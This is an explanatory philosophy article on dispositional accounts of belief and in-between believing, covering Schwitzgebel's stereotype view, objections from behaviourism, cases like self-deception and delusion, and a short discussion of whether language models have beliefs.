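# Degrees of Believing: Dispositional Accounts of Belief and Their Application to Animals and AI

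## Belief, dispositions and three kinds of more and less

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. People believe, for example, that they have heads, that it is the twenty-first century, and that a mug is on the desk. The word need not suggest faith, as in "I believe in God", or doubt, as in "I believe the shop is open, but ring first". Dispositional accounts hold that believing something consists in a pattern of tendencies to say certain things, act in certain ways, feel surprise at certain discoveries and draw certain conclusions. A person can match such a pattern closely or loosely, so these accounts allow for states between belief and its absence. Philosophers developed them mainly with human beings in mind, but now also apply them to dogs, robots and the language models behind chatbots.

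What a person believes is a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so people who speak different languages can hold the same belief. Belief is one of several attitudes to propositions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life; someone else might fear, doubt or believe it. Unlike a desire, a belief is mistaken if its proposition is false. If there is no beer in the fridge, someone who believes there is has made a mistake, but someone who merely wants there to be has not.

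In everyday psychology, beliefs and desires together explain what people do. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Experimenters also use beliefs to explain behavior. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a placebo design in which researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that they are getting nicotine and the other half that they are not. Comparing the four groups separates the effect of the drug from the effect of the belief. Gu and colleagues found in 2015 that believing one was getting nicotine had a larger effect on cravings than actually getting it.

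A belief in this sense is a lasting state, distinct from the thought that sometimes expresses it. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought crosses his mind only now and then, but he still believes it while he reads his email or sleeps. Philosophers call the passing thought an *occurrent* belief, or simply a judgment, and the lasting state a *standing* or *dispositional* belief. The term "dispositional" can mislead, because people can use it without accepting a dispositional account of what belief is. Someone who thinks of beliefs as items in a mental store can call an item dispositional while it is stored and occurrent while the mind is using it. A strict dispositionalist may say that the passing thought is not a belief at all, only one of the things a believer is apt to do.

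Judgments do not always become standing beliefs. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben sees at once that he must take another route, but he drives to the bridge the next morning and again the morning after that.

### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something if a certain condition holds. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the general form: if condition C holds, then object O will, or is likely to, enter state S. Salt tends to dissolve if put in water. Being put in water is the *trigger*, and dissolving is the *manifestation*. A salt crystal that never leaves a dry cellar is still soluble, because the disposition concerns what would happen if it were put in water.

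A hot temper has the same form, but with several triggers and several manifestations. Hot-tempered people respond angrily to minor provocations, cool off slowly after a fight, and feel and show frustration quickly when something thwarts them. Some of these manifestations are feelings that nobody else can see. A person can also have some of these tendencies without the others, which isn't possible for salt.

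Statements of this kind have an unstated condition, "all else being equal". Salt will not dissolve in water already saturated with salt. A hot-tempered man may take an insult quietly from someone with a gun, or from an interviewer whose job he wants. Nobody concludes from this that the salt is insoluble or that the man is even-tempered.

It is surprisingly hard to do without the clause. The obvious attempt is what philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states in roughly this form:

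*An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case.*

A fragile glass surrounded by packing material would not break if struck. The analysis therefore implies that it has no disposition to break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Some philosophers accept the implication and say that the packed glass has a different disposition, to break when struck *without packing*. Others think the case shows that something can mask a disposition without removing it.

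Another counterexample involves a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead as long as nothing touches it. Similarly, a resident with no view about a proposed bypass may form one while answering a pollster, and the answer is then poor evidence of what the resident thought beforehand.

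The clause can't excuse every failure. If a supposedly hot-tempered man stays calm with rude waiters, slow drivers and irritating relatives, the description is wrong. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will find a single rule for telling good excuses from bad ones. He says people instead weigh how wide a range of circumstances the tendency fails in and how much those circumstances matter. He adds that ordinary generalisations have the same problem. Traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows at around five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday or a freak snowstorm has closed the roads, and nobody could list every exception.

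### Confidence, closeness and entrenchment

"She more or less believes it" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

It can be about *credence*, the degree of confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The usual way to attach a number is to imagine a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. To someone whose credence that it is open is *p*, the ticket is worth *p* × $1 + (1 − *p*) × $0, or *p* dollars, so they should pay no more than that. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 3/4 and should pay at most 75 cents.

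It can also be about *closeness to a paradigm case*, meaning how nearly her state resembles a clear, central example of believing. Dispositional accounts measure this against a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with believing the proposition in question. A paradigmatic belief matches the stereotype in nearly every respect. An in-between belief matches it in some important respects but not others, so neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right. Calling this a scale is a simplification, because people can depart from the stereotype in different ways. Schwitzgebel compares belief to character traits. Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, and Tim is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. One could call Villia 90 per cent honest, but that would leave out where she is dishonest, which matters to anyone thinking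 of dating her.

The third possibility is *entrenchment*, which is how hard the belief is to dislodge by argument, evidence or pressure. A belief can be more entrenched against one of these than another. For example, a person may keep a belief through every argument but give it up when a friend disapproves.

Ben's case shows the difference between confidence and closeness. While he is reading the email, he would bet almost anything that the bridge is closed, and he would say so again whenever the subject came up. But he sets off along the old route, allows no extra time, and forgets that the new route would take him past the dry cleaner's. A credence of 0.5 would misdescribe him, since he never thinks that the bridge is as likely to be open as closed. A lottery may provide another example of high confidence without belief. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 tickets has a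 credence of 0.9999 that she will lose. Some philosophers, though not all, find it natural to say that she does not *believe* she will lose, because she still regards the matter as open, but that she does believe her son is at school, even though she is less sure of it.

High confidence can also go with very little entrenchment. A person who has never had reason to wonder may be quite certain that "LOL" stands for "lots of love", yet give up the belief as soon as someone explains that it stands for "laughing out loud". Entrenchment can differ even when confidence is exactly equal. Ann and Bea draw balls from separate urns, putting each ball back. Each estimates the chance that the next ball will be red by Laplace's rule of succession, (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *r* is the number of red balls in *n* draws. Ann has made 8 draws, all red, so her credence is 9/10. Bea has made 998 draws, 899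 of them red, so her credence is 900/1000, also 9/10. Each then draws three white balls in a row. Ann's credence falls to 9/13, about 0.69, while Bea's falls to 900/1003, still about 0.90.

A belief can have a high degree of closeness without being entrenched. Someone who fully believes there is beer in the fridge says so, offers a guest a bottle and goes to the kitchen expecting to find it there, but gives up the belief on seeing an empty shelf. Capgras delusion is roughly the opposite case. People with the delusion assert that an identical-looking impostor has replaced a relative or close friend, and such delusions tend to resist contrary evidence. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a belief, a different sort of state, or something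 in between.

### Surface and inner structure

Anyone can accept these distinctions, whatever they take belief to be. The central dispute is whether believing something consists in being disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways, or in having an inner structure, such as a stored representation, that produces those dispositions.

The two sides will usually agree about what healthy adult human beings believe. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, takes the surface side, but he allows that a matching representation might turn out to be present whenever someone believes something. He only declines to *define* belief by it. Those who favour inner structure expect a believer to show much of the pattern in ordinary circumstances, and they treat the pattern as an effect of the belief and as evidence for it.

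The answers differ when the believer is strange enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. He behaves in every way like someone who believes that a field goal is worth three points, but nobody knows what is inside his head. If belief is a pattern of behaviour, Rudolfo believes this whatever is inside his head. If belief requires a certain inner structure, his neighbours have good evidence that he believes it, but a scan could still prove them wrong. An intermediate position includes conscious experience in the surface pattern. Schwitzgebel holds a view of this kind in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, and on his view the neighbours would also need to know whether Rudolfo feels anything.

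Language models raise a similar question to the invented case of Rudolfo, and they are in daily use. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece (a word or part of a word). It calculates these probabilities using a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*. Developers set the weights by *training*, in which the program processes an enormous body of text and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. *Finetuning* is further training, usually on much less material, that shifts the weights towards particular behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. In chatbots, it leads the model to write the lines of one character, a helpful assistant, although the same weights can produce a pirate's lines if the text calls for them. The weights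 ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation, but earlier remarks affect later ones because they remain in the *context*, the text the model takes as input for each new piece. While processing text, the model also computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its internal activations. Researchers can examine these with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from them. To build a probe for truth, they collect the activations *h* for many sentences labelled true or false, and find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w · h + b* tends to be positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. They then test the formula on sentences they didn't use to fit it.

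The model's probabilities for the next piece of text concern wording, so they are not credences, although they resemble them. A model asked for the capital of France might divide its probability among "Paris", "The" and "It", even though all three openings lead to the same answer.

In humans, the parts of the pattern mostly occur together. People who say that the ice is thin also tend to keep off it. A dog has the part that shows in movement and expectation but cannot speak, while a language model that only exchanges text has just the verbal part. An account of belief based on humans has to settle which parts matter, and whether anything behind them matters more. Older discussions could treat machines as a side issue because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature held that thermostats and chess computers have beliefs only on a strongly dispositional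 view, or else only in a borrowed sense. Language models make that assumption harder to maintain, because they might qualify on other views as well if their internal representations are rich enough.

The answer also matters in practice. When a person says something false, listeners want to know whether it was a mistake or a lie, which depends on what the speaker believed. People already ask the same about chatbots, and the question has a straightforward answer only if the chatbot has beliefs.

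## Belief as a match to a set of dispositions

Schwitzgebel traces his account of belief to a short passage in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). According to Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily says so to herself and others. She agrees with people who say it, objects to people who deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She also tends to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

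Ryle's skater imagines an accident, which nobody else can observe. Many readers have nevertheless taken Ryle for a behaviourist, someone who thinks that statements about the mind are really statements about outward behaviour. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, collects other passages in which Ryle writes freely about daydreams, feelings and silent monologues, and concludes that Ryle was not a behaviourist. Schwitzgebel is less sure, and counts Ryle as a wavering ally because Ryle sometimes seems to suggest that we could do without private experience altogether.

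Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a simpler formula, which she developed in papers up to 1990. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, summarises it as the view that to believe in a state of affairs is to tend to act in ways that would make sense if it were real, given one's circumstances, wants and needs. Marcus wanted her account to cover animals and children too young to talk. She thought that they make choices and have beliefs, and that believing therefore can't consist in inwardly agreeing to a sentence. Richard sees something in this but thinks it is a mistake to *define* belief by behaviour. The formula does leave out the dispositions on Ryle's list that the skater doesn't express outwardly.

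### The 2002 account

Schwitzgebel explicitly includes private mental states in his account. His main example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. The dispositional stereotype for this belief includes *behavioural* dispositions, such as saying that there is beer in the fridge when someone asks, or going to the fridge when he wants a beer. It includes *phenomenal* dispositions (dispositions to have conscious experiences), such as feeling surprised if he opens the door and finds no beer, or sometimes saying silently to himself that there is some in there. It also includes *cognitive* dispositions to enter mental states that are not purely a matter of experience, such as concluding that there is beer in the house, or forming new desires and habits that fit the belief. Some dispositions are mixed. If the beer seems to have run out, Joe may search the fridge anxiously, which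 involves both behaviour and feeling.

Nobody could finish this list, and people don't learn it item by item. They can say how someone would act if he believed that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, although the idea has probably never occurred to them. So Schwitzgebel defines the stereotype as the cluster of dispositions people are *apt* to associate with a belief, whether or not they ever have. People won't all come up with the same cluster, just as they don't entirely agree about what a typical chair is like, but they agree about most of the central dispositions.

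On his definition, to believe that P is to match the stereotype for believing that P "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". Someone with every disposition in the stereotype believes that P, and someone with none of them doesn't. Between these extremes, attributing the belief becomes more apt as the person has more of the dispositions and as those dispositions are more central to the stereotype. A person can also have a disposition to a greater or lesser degree, which adds another source of vagueness.

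No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. The most likely candidate for a sufficient one is the disposition to feel inner agreement when thinking a sentence that states the belief. But people sometimes feel this about sentences they don't really understand, and people who deceive themselves can feel it too.

Schwitzgebel models his account of belief on personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think in the ways people associate with extraversion. People who call her an extravert are referring to those tendencies, not to whatever in her brain is responsible for them. A being with the same tendencies and a very different brain would be just as extraverted. Schwitzgebel later extended the approach to desires, hopes, resentment, trust and love in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012).

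People tolerate more inconsistency in personality traits than in beliefs. Someone who is outgoing at some parties and withdrawn at others for no obvious reason seems odd but not alarming. If her behaviour about the beer changed from hour to hour without explanation, her friends would worry. Schwitzgebel's blog post *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015) suggests a practical reason. Creatures do better if they keep track of what is going on around them and act accordingly, and they can't do that if their dispositions splinter. The stereotypes therefore describe how people usually think and act and, to some extent, how others think they *ought* to.

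### Excused and unexcused failures

Suppose that a bomb will go off if Joe speaks. A thirsty guest asks whether there is any beer, and Joe stays silent. The stereotype leads us to expect an answer, but nobody would conclude from his silence that he doesn't believe there is beer in the fridge. The bomb *excuses* his failure to answer, and an excused failure doesn't count at all against attributing the belief. Schwitzgebel would also excuse Joe if he had blacked out, didn't understand the guest's language, or wanted to keep the beer for himself.

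Now suppose that Joe says there is no beer. No one is threatening him, he understands the question and he isn't lying. This failure is unexcused, so the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Or suppose he knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but not that Budweiser is a beer. His ignorance partly excuses him, but it also makes it less clear what he believes.

Outward behaviour is the easiest part of the pattern to block. An armed man can stop Joe from saying almost anything, but he can't so easily stop him from feeling surprised at an empty fridge. Schwitzgebel thinks it is hard, though perhaps not impossible, to imagine someone who fully believes there is beer in the fridge but wouldn't be at all surprised to find none.

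Schwitzgebel doubts that any single rule could separate excused failures from real ones, even the most obvious candidate, which is that a failure is excused if it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances and the pattern holds outside them. This rule would excuse Joe's silence when the bomb keeps him quiet, because he is still thinking about his beer and would offer it if someone defused the bomb. It would not excuse his sincere denial that he has any, because we expect the pattern to fail elsewhere too. For example, he will probably buy more on the way home.

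Schwitzgebel thinks the proposed rule is true but adds nothing. Saying that the stereotype holds "all else being equal" already means that it tolerates exceptions which leave it broadly accurate. The rule repeats this without specifying *which* exceptions those are. To identify them, we have to know about bombs, stinginess and Budweiser, and also why we are asking. For example, if Joe's tongue can't form the words, this excuses his silence when we want to know what he believes, but not when a doctor wants to know how well his tongue works.

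Even without a rule, a generous observer can't excuse whatever she likes, because an excuse has consequences that people can check. If Joe is silent because of the bomb, he should talk once the bomb is gone.

### Which dispositions count

Even a failure that nothing excuses may not matter much, depending on why someone is asking about the belief. Schwitzgebel describes a child studying for a test who reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620. She remembers the sentence, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620, and she may picture the scene quite wrongly. It seems fine to say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if the question is how she will do in a quiz on dates, but not if the question is what she understands about American history. Her state of mind is the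 same in both cases, but the best short description of it changes with the question.

Schwitzgebel applies the same idea to Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth puzzle. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical compound, which nobody there can distinguish from water. Wayne lives on Earth, and his double, Dwayne, lives on Twin Earth. Many people judge that only Wayne has beliefs about water. This seems to be a problem for a dispositional account, because the two men seem to have identical dispositions. But some dispositions involve a person's surroundings or past. For example, only Wayne is disposed to treat a glass of water as the same kind of stuff he drank as a child. Whether this difference matters depends on the occasion. If the two were engineers on a water-treatment project and someone secretly swapped them, Wayne's colleagues could rightly say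 that Dwayne has the same opinions about water treatment as Wayne.

A numerical illustration can make the role of context easier to see, though Schwitzgebel gives no formula himself. This one uses his example of Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school. She cheerfully agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in -a are feminine, thinking of words like *mesa* and *vaca*. But she has also met words like *anarquista*, which is masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she uses them correctly. She would withdraw the rule if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does.

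Give each disposition a strength *s* between 0 and 1, for how fully Ellen has it, and a weight *w* for how much it matters on the occasion. Then

*score = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w)*

| Disposition | Strength | Weight in a debate about the rule | Weight when speaking Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assents to the rule | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Treats new -a nouns as feminine | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Treats -ista words as always feminine | 0 | 1 | 5 |
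| Applies the rule silently when writing | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who wants to know which side Ellen would take in a debate gets (4 + 3 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.8, and might say without much hesitation that she believes the rule. Someone who wants to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation gets (1 + 2 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.4, and probably shouldn't say that she believes it.

People with different dispositions can get the same score. Suppose a classmate, Dan, half remembers the rule and follows it hesitantly, so that he has all four dispositions at strength 0.4. His score for speaking Spanish is 0.4, the same as Ellen's, but they will make different mistakes. Dan will stumble over *mesa*, which Ellen always gets right. The score also depends on how one divides up the list. If "assents when a teacher asks" and "assents when a friend asks" were separate rows with a weight of 4 each,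 Ellen's score for the debate would rise to 12/14, or about 0.86, and the account gives no basis for deciding which list is correct. Schwitzgebel advises describing the mix of dispositions instead, which here means saying that Ellen accepts the rule when she thinks about it in general and handles the exceptions correctly when she meets them.

The score is also not a credence. Ellen's score doubles when the question changes from her conversation to the debate, but she doesn't become more confident. She is quite sure of the rule when she states it and quite sure of her grammar when she calls a male anarchist *el anarquista*. A rational person's credences in a proposition and its negation must also add up to 1, but these scores need not. Someone who has never heard of Spanish would score close to 0 both for the belief that all these nouns are feminine and for the belief that some aren't.

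Low confidence is still one way of matching a stereotype badly. If Joe were only fairly sure about the beer, he would say "let me check" instead of offering the guest one, and an empty fridge would surprise him less. Schwitzgebel finds it artificial to count anything above 0.5 as a belief, like insisting that a colour which is 55 per cent yellow, 25 per cent blue and 20 per cent red is really yellow.

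### Objections inherited from behaviourism

By the time Schwitzgebel wrote, most philosophers thought dispositional accounts had failed along with behaviourism. Owens takes Rudolf Carnap's version of behaviourism as his model. Carnap held that a statement is meaningful only if observations could count for or against it, so he translated every statement about a mind into one about how a body is disposed to react. "Mr A is excited" became a claim about Mr A's pulse, his breathing and how he would answer questions.

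Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that no such translation can work for belief, because what people do depends on many beliefs and desires at once. Geronimo may believe that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes, but he will go there only if he wants to meet her and has a rough idea of the way. Owens considers a behaviourist who tries to allow for this by saying that believing it is raining means being disposed to use an umbrella outdoors, unless one wants to get wet. The behaviourist must now translate "wants to get wet" too, and the obvious translation is "is disposed to go out in the rain without an umbrella". Someone who believes it is raining is then disposed to use an umbrella unless she is disposed not to, which is true of everybody.

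The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible solution, named after Frank Ramsey, which is to translate all the mental terms at once. One writes down everything that beliefs and desires jointly lead people to do and replaces each mental term with a variable. A small part of the result might be that there are states *x* and *y* such that anyone in both tends to carry an umbrella, while anyone in *x* but not *y* tends to say "it's raining" and leave the umbrella at home. In the full version, *x* would be the belief that it is raining and *y* the desire to stay dry, but neither term would appear in the sentence. Philosophers didn't discuss this method widely until after the older dispositional accounts had gone out of fashion.

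Schwitzgebel accepted Chisholm's point in 2002. He wanted to know when we can say that a particular person believes a particular thing, and his answer could mention her desires and other beliefs. That would be circular only if he were trying to replace all talk about the mind with talk about something else, which he wasn't. In his later paper on superficialism, he moves partway toward such a replacement, suggesting that one could ideally use Ramsey's method to remove the terms for cognitive dispositions, leaving only behaviour and conscious experience.

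Many philosophers wanted a dispositional account of belief because they hoped it would show how a purely physical thing could have a mind. An account that explains belief partly by desire and experience, as this reply does, is compatible with the view that a purely physical thing could have a mind, but does little to support it.

Other objections imagine beings whose behaviour doesn't show what they feel or believe. Hilary Putnam's "super-spartans" (1963) feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs of it. Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" (1994) have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. Both are serious problems for the view that only behaviour counts. Schwitzgebel replies that these beings still have the right phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. For example, a weather watcher can expect rain, feel surprised when the sun comes out,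 and draw conclusions about tomorrow. If it did none of this, there would be no reason to think it had beliefs. He adds that these beings have ordinary excuses for their lack of behaviour, since the super-spartans have reasons to hide their pain and the weather watchers can't move.

The argument here relies mostly on the appeal to experience. Excuses usually apply to someone who would act if the obstacle went away, as in the case of Joe and his bomb. A weather watcher was never able to act, and it is debatable whether it has a blocked disposition to take shelter or none at all.

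Appealing to experience doesn't answer the objection that beliefs *cause* actions, whereas a disposition seems only to describe what someone tends to do. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" often introduces a disposition, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. In 2002 he also allowed people to identify a belief with the physical state underlying the dispositions, as long as that state and the pattern of dispositions always occur together.

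Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think that Chisholm's argument still defeats the account. Someone who thinks a cup contains hemlock will normally leave it alone, but Socrates was certain that his did and drank it anyway. In their view, beliefs dispose people to do or feel particular things only in combination with other mental states, unlike greed or a short temper, which show themselves in definite ways. They suspect that the beer example seems convincing only because so many people like beer and offer it to guests. Believing that it is 6.30 a.m. makes one person jump out of bed and another go back to sleep, and it may lead to something else on a battlefield. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any usual behaviour associated with it, except perhaps saying so when someone asks and one wants to be helpful, which they call a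 "lamentably thin" stereotype. They compare defining a belief by its dispositions to defining the distance between two towns by how long it takes to travel between them by various means of transport.

I think they are right that most beliefs have no familiar outward style in the way that greed does.

The stereotype for the Napoleon belief is less thin once it includes cognitive and phenomenal dispositions. Someone with this belief will infer that Napoleon died on an island, doubt a guide who points out his deathbed in Paris, and feel puzzled by a novel that has him die in Moscow. These reactions also depend on other beliefs, but Schwitzgebel's account allows for that. It is harder to explain how people know what belongs on such an open-ended list. Presumably they consider the belief's content and work out what a person with given desires would do if she took it to be true. Moore and Botterill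 would say this shows that the information comes first and the dispositions follow from it. A dispositionalist can accept that people compile the list this way and still deny that a believer needs anything beyond the dispositions on it.

Owens, also a dispositionalist, gives up the separate stereotypes for each belief. He thinks that the beliefs, desires and traits people attribute to someone together describe her whole dispositional profile. This fits Chisholm's point well, since no belief then needs its own pattern. But this view makes it harder to say how closely someone matches a particular belief, which is what the stereotypes were for.

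### Reasons for staying at the surface

Answering objections doesn't show that belief is a matter of the surface pattern. Schwitzgebel offers two main arguments for superficialism, the view that what someone believes depends only on readily observed facts. He counts behaviour and conscious experience as part of the surface, but not brain states or the basic architecture of the mind.

One argument appeals to intuitions about two cases. In the first, an alien whose inner workings are as different from ours as possible sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, it thinks less of anyone who wears them, and it feels what a human who loathed them would feel. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people would happily say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. In the second, a being built as much like us as possible has no tendency to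 avoid the dungarees, to think badly of people who wear them, or to agree with a friend who calls them ugly. It seems wrong to say that this being finds them hideous, whatever is in its head.

The alien is the more telling case because philosophers who take beliefs to be stored representations must choose between the pattern of dispositions and the inner structure. They don't face that choice with the second being, since they usually also require the representation to be available for reasoning and decisions, and so they too can deny that the being has the belief.

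Intuitions also become less firm when someone has only some of the dispositions that usually go together. If someone avoided plaid dungarees and called them hideous, but secretly felt delighted when she saw them, or experienced nothing except the sound of a trumpet, people would hesitate to say what she believed. Schwitzgebel takes this as support for his view, because our willingness to attribute belief seems to vary with the dispositions. But the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks the ordinary concept of belief involves stored inner states that cause behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that ordinary thinking probably contains both ideas. If so, intuitions alone can't settle the matter.

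His other argument is practical. Suppose you want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees, because you are choosing her a birthday present or because your new boyfriend wears them. You want to know what she would do, feel and conclude. The architecture of her mind matters to you only because it supports these dispositions.

Schwitzgebel then imagines that we reserve the word "belief" for people with the usual architecture and say that people with a different one have "schmeliefs". Your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan schmelieves it. They act, feel and reason about dungarees in the same way. You would soon want a word for what they have in common, say "lululieve". You would use it far more often than the other two, and it is the only one you could apply to a new acquaintance without knowing how her mind works. Schwitzgebel concludes that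 "lululieve" is what people meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

The example gives good reason to think people need a word for the shared pattern, but it doesn't show that the narrower words would be useless. A drug that disrupted the way Trina stores information might have no effect on Jordan, so their neurologist would want to distinguish their cases. Critics call Schwitzgebel's view unscientific for leaving inner architecture out of the definition of belief, but he doesn't object to that kind of research. His claim is about the word that serves most ordinary purposes.

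Schwitzgebel uses the same practical test to decide which dispositions count towards belief. He includes experience because people care about the inner lives of others, and he would call a being with no experience at all an in-between believer at best. But he admits that people often care more about what others do than about what they feel, and he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural account defended on these grounds. He objects more firmly to the opposite error of treating sincere agreement with a statement as enough for believing it. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2020) argues that full belief also requires living accordingly, because that is what matters most to people who ask what someone believes.

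## Cases between believing and not believing

Geraldine's teenage son, Adam, smokes marijuana. She criticises a friend's parenting because his daughter takes drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When her husband worries about Adam's behaviour, she defends the boy. But when Adam comes home at two in the morning with bloodshot eyes, she feels afraid and suspicious, accuses him of smoking, and sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back.

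Schwitzgebel uses Geraldine as an example of someone in between, who neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe that Adam smokes. She partly fits the stereotype for that belief because she fears and suspects that he smokes, can tell when he is lying, and is occasionally willing to say so. But she does not reliably agree when someone raises the subject, take her husband's worries seriously, or conclude that her family has the same trouble as her friend's. Calling this self-deception is only roughly right, since at times she would admit the truth without hesitation.

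Juliet, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, never wavers in what she says. She is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely, privately agrees with it, and is shocked by openly racist remarks. But on the first day of term, the Black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a Black student, and it takes more evidence to convince her that a Black job applicant is capable. Her bias also affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it, though her efforts sometimes come across as patronising.

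Juliet lacks certain judgments about particular people, as well as certain feelings and habits. Her case is therefore broader than a biased score on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how well people sort faces and words in different pairings. Schwitzgebel says such a score might not be enough by itself to call someone racist in the way Juliet is. The same structure also appears in cases that don't involve race. Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism, repeatedly and sincerely judges that death is not bad, yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain.

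### Learning, forgetting and other familiar mixtures

People can also be in between believing and not believing without any inner conflict. When he wrote his 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel was gradually forgetting the phone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. Just after he moved out, he could recite it easily. Later he had to make an effort to remember it, and sometimes he couldn't without a prompt. He expected that he might one day only be able to pick it out from a list, and eventually not even do that. Depending on the prompt, he could be very sure of the number or have no idea, so the change wasn't simply a steady decline in confidence. Learning often goes the other way. A child may at first use a new idea only when an adult prompts her or arranges the task to help, and then need less and less help.

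Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, objects to a similar example, in which Schwitzgebel slowly forgets the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall from him at university. Rowbottom argues that even when they were neighbours, Schwitzgebel wouldn't have remembered the name if he had been blind drunk. If failing to remember in some situations makes a belief in-between, then every belief is in-between. Treating drunkenness as an excuse answers most of this objection, because drunkenness is temporary and interferes with nearly everything a person knows, whereas decades later Schwitzgebel fails to recall the name even when sober. Rowbottom also suggests that a belief might vanish all at once, when the memory becomes impossible to reach. Forgetting would then end at a definite point, but until then someone who can only pick the name from a list would count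 as believing it just as much as someone who uses it every day.

Schwitzgebel lists several common ways of falling short of a stereotype. One is failing to draw an obvious conclusion from what one knows, as Ellen does with her rule about Spanish nouns. The table gives others.

| Pattern | What the person can or will do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Practical skill without verbal assent | A driver turns the wheel at the right moment to get into her driveway | She can't say when or how far to turn it |
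| Recognition without recall | A man agrees at once when someone suggests an old acquaintance's surname | He can't produce the name himself |
| Unconscious belief | A patient asserts something under hypnosis and has symptoms that seem to fit it | She won't accept it even privately, because the thought is unpleasant |
| Ignorance of a related fact | Pierre says in English that London is ugly | He denies it in French, because he doesn't know that "Londres" is London |

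These mixtures seem less puzzling because they are familiar. Schwitzgebel thinks they seem irrational roughly to the extent that simple reflection would remove them. Ellen only has to think of *anarquista* to remove her mixture, but the driver may never be able to describe what her hands do, even after reflection.

### Delusion

In delusion, much more of the pattern can be missing. Patients with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced a relative, but Porcher (2015) writes in *Can Dispositionalism about Belief Vindicate Doxasticism about Delusion?* that they often don't search for the missing person. Most don't draw the obvious consequences of what they say, and their wider view of the world hardly changes. They are also often unmoved by what may have happened to their relative.

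Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, argues that many such patients are in between believing and not believing. She is responding to the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who holds that most delusions are beliefs because they are irrational in the same ways as many ordinary beliefs. Tumulty accepts the comparison but suggests that some of those ordinary states aren't full beliefs either. She also denies that we must find some other attitude, such as imagining, for the patient to have, just as we needn't find another song that someone is singing when she can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two".

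Whether a patient believes his delusion depends largely on why he doesn't act on it. In *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* (2011), Tumulty distinguishes holding back a disposition from not having it. Someone planning a surprise party says nothing about it in front of the guest of honour, but she is still disposed to talk about it. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may have lost the disposition to state his opinions. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, who argue that delusions are beliefs, suggest that patients hold back because they fear that doctors will commit them to a psychiatric hospital. Tumulty agrees that this fear could explain a patient's inaction, as long as he also thinks he couldn't look for his wife from the hospital. Otherwise, a man who loved her would presumably take the risk.

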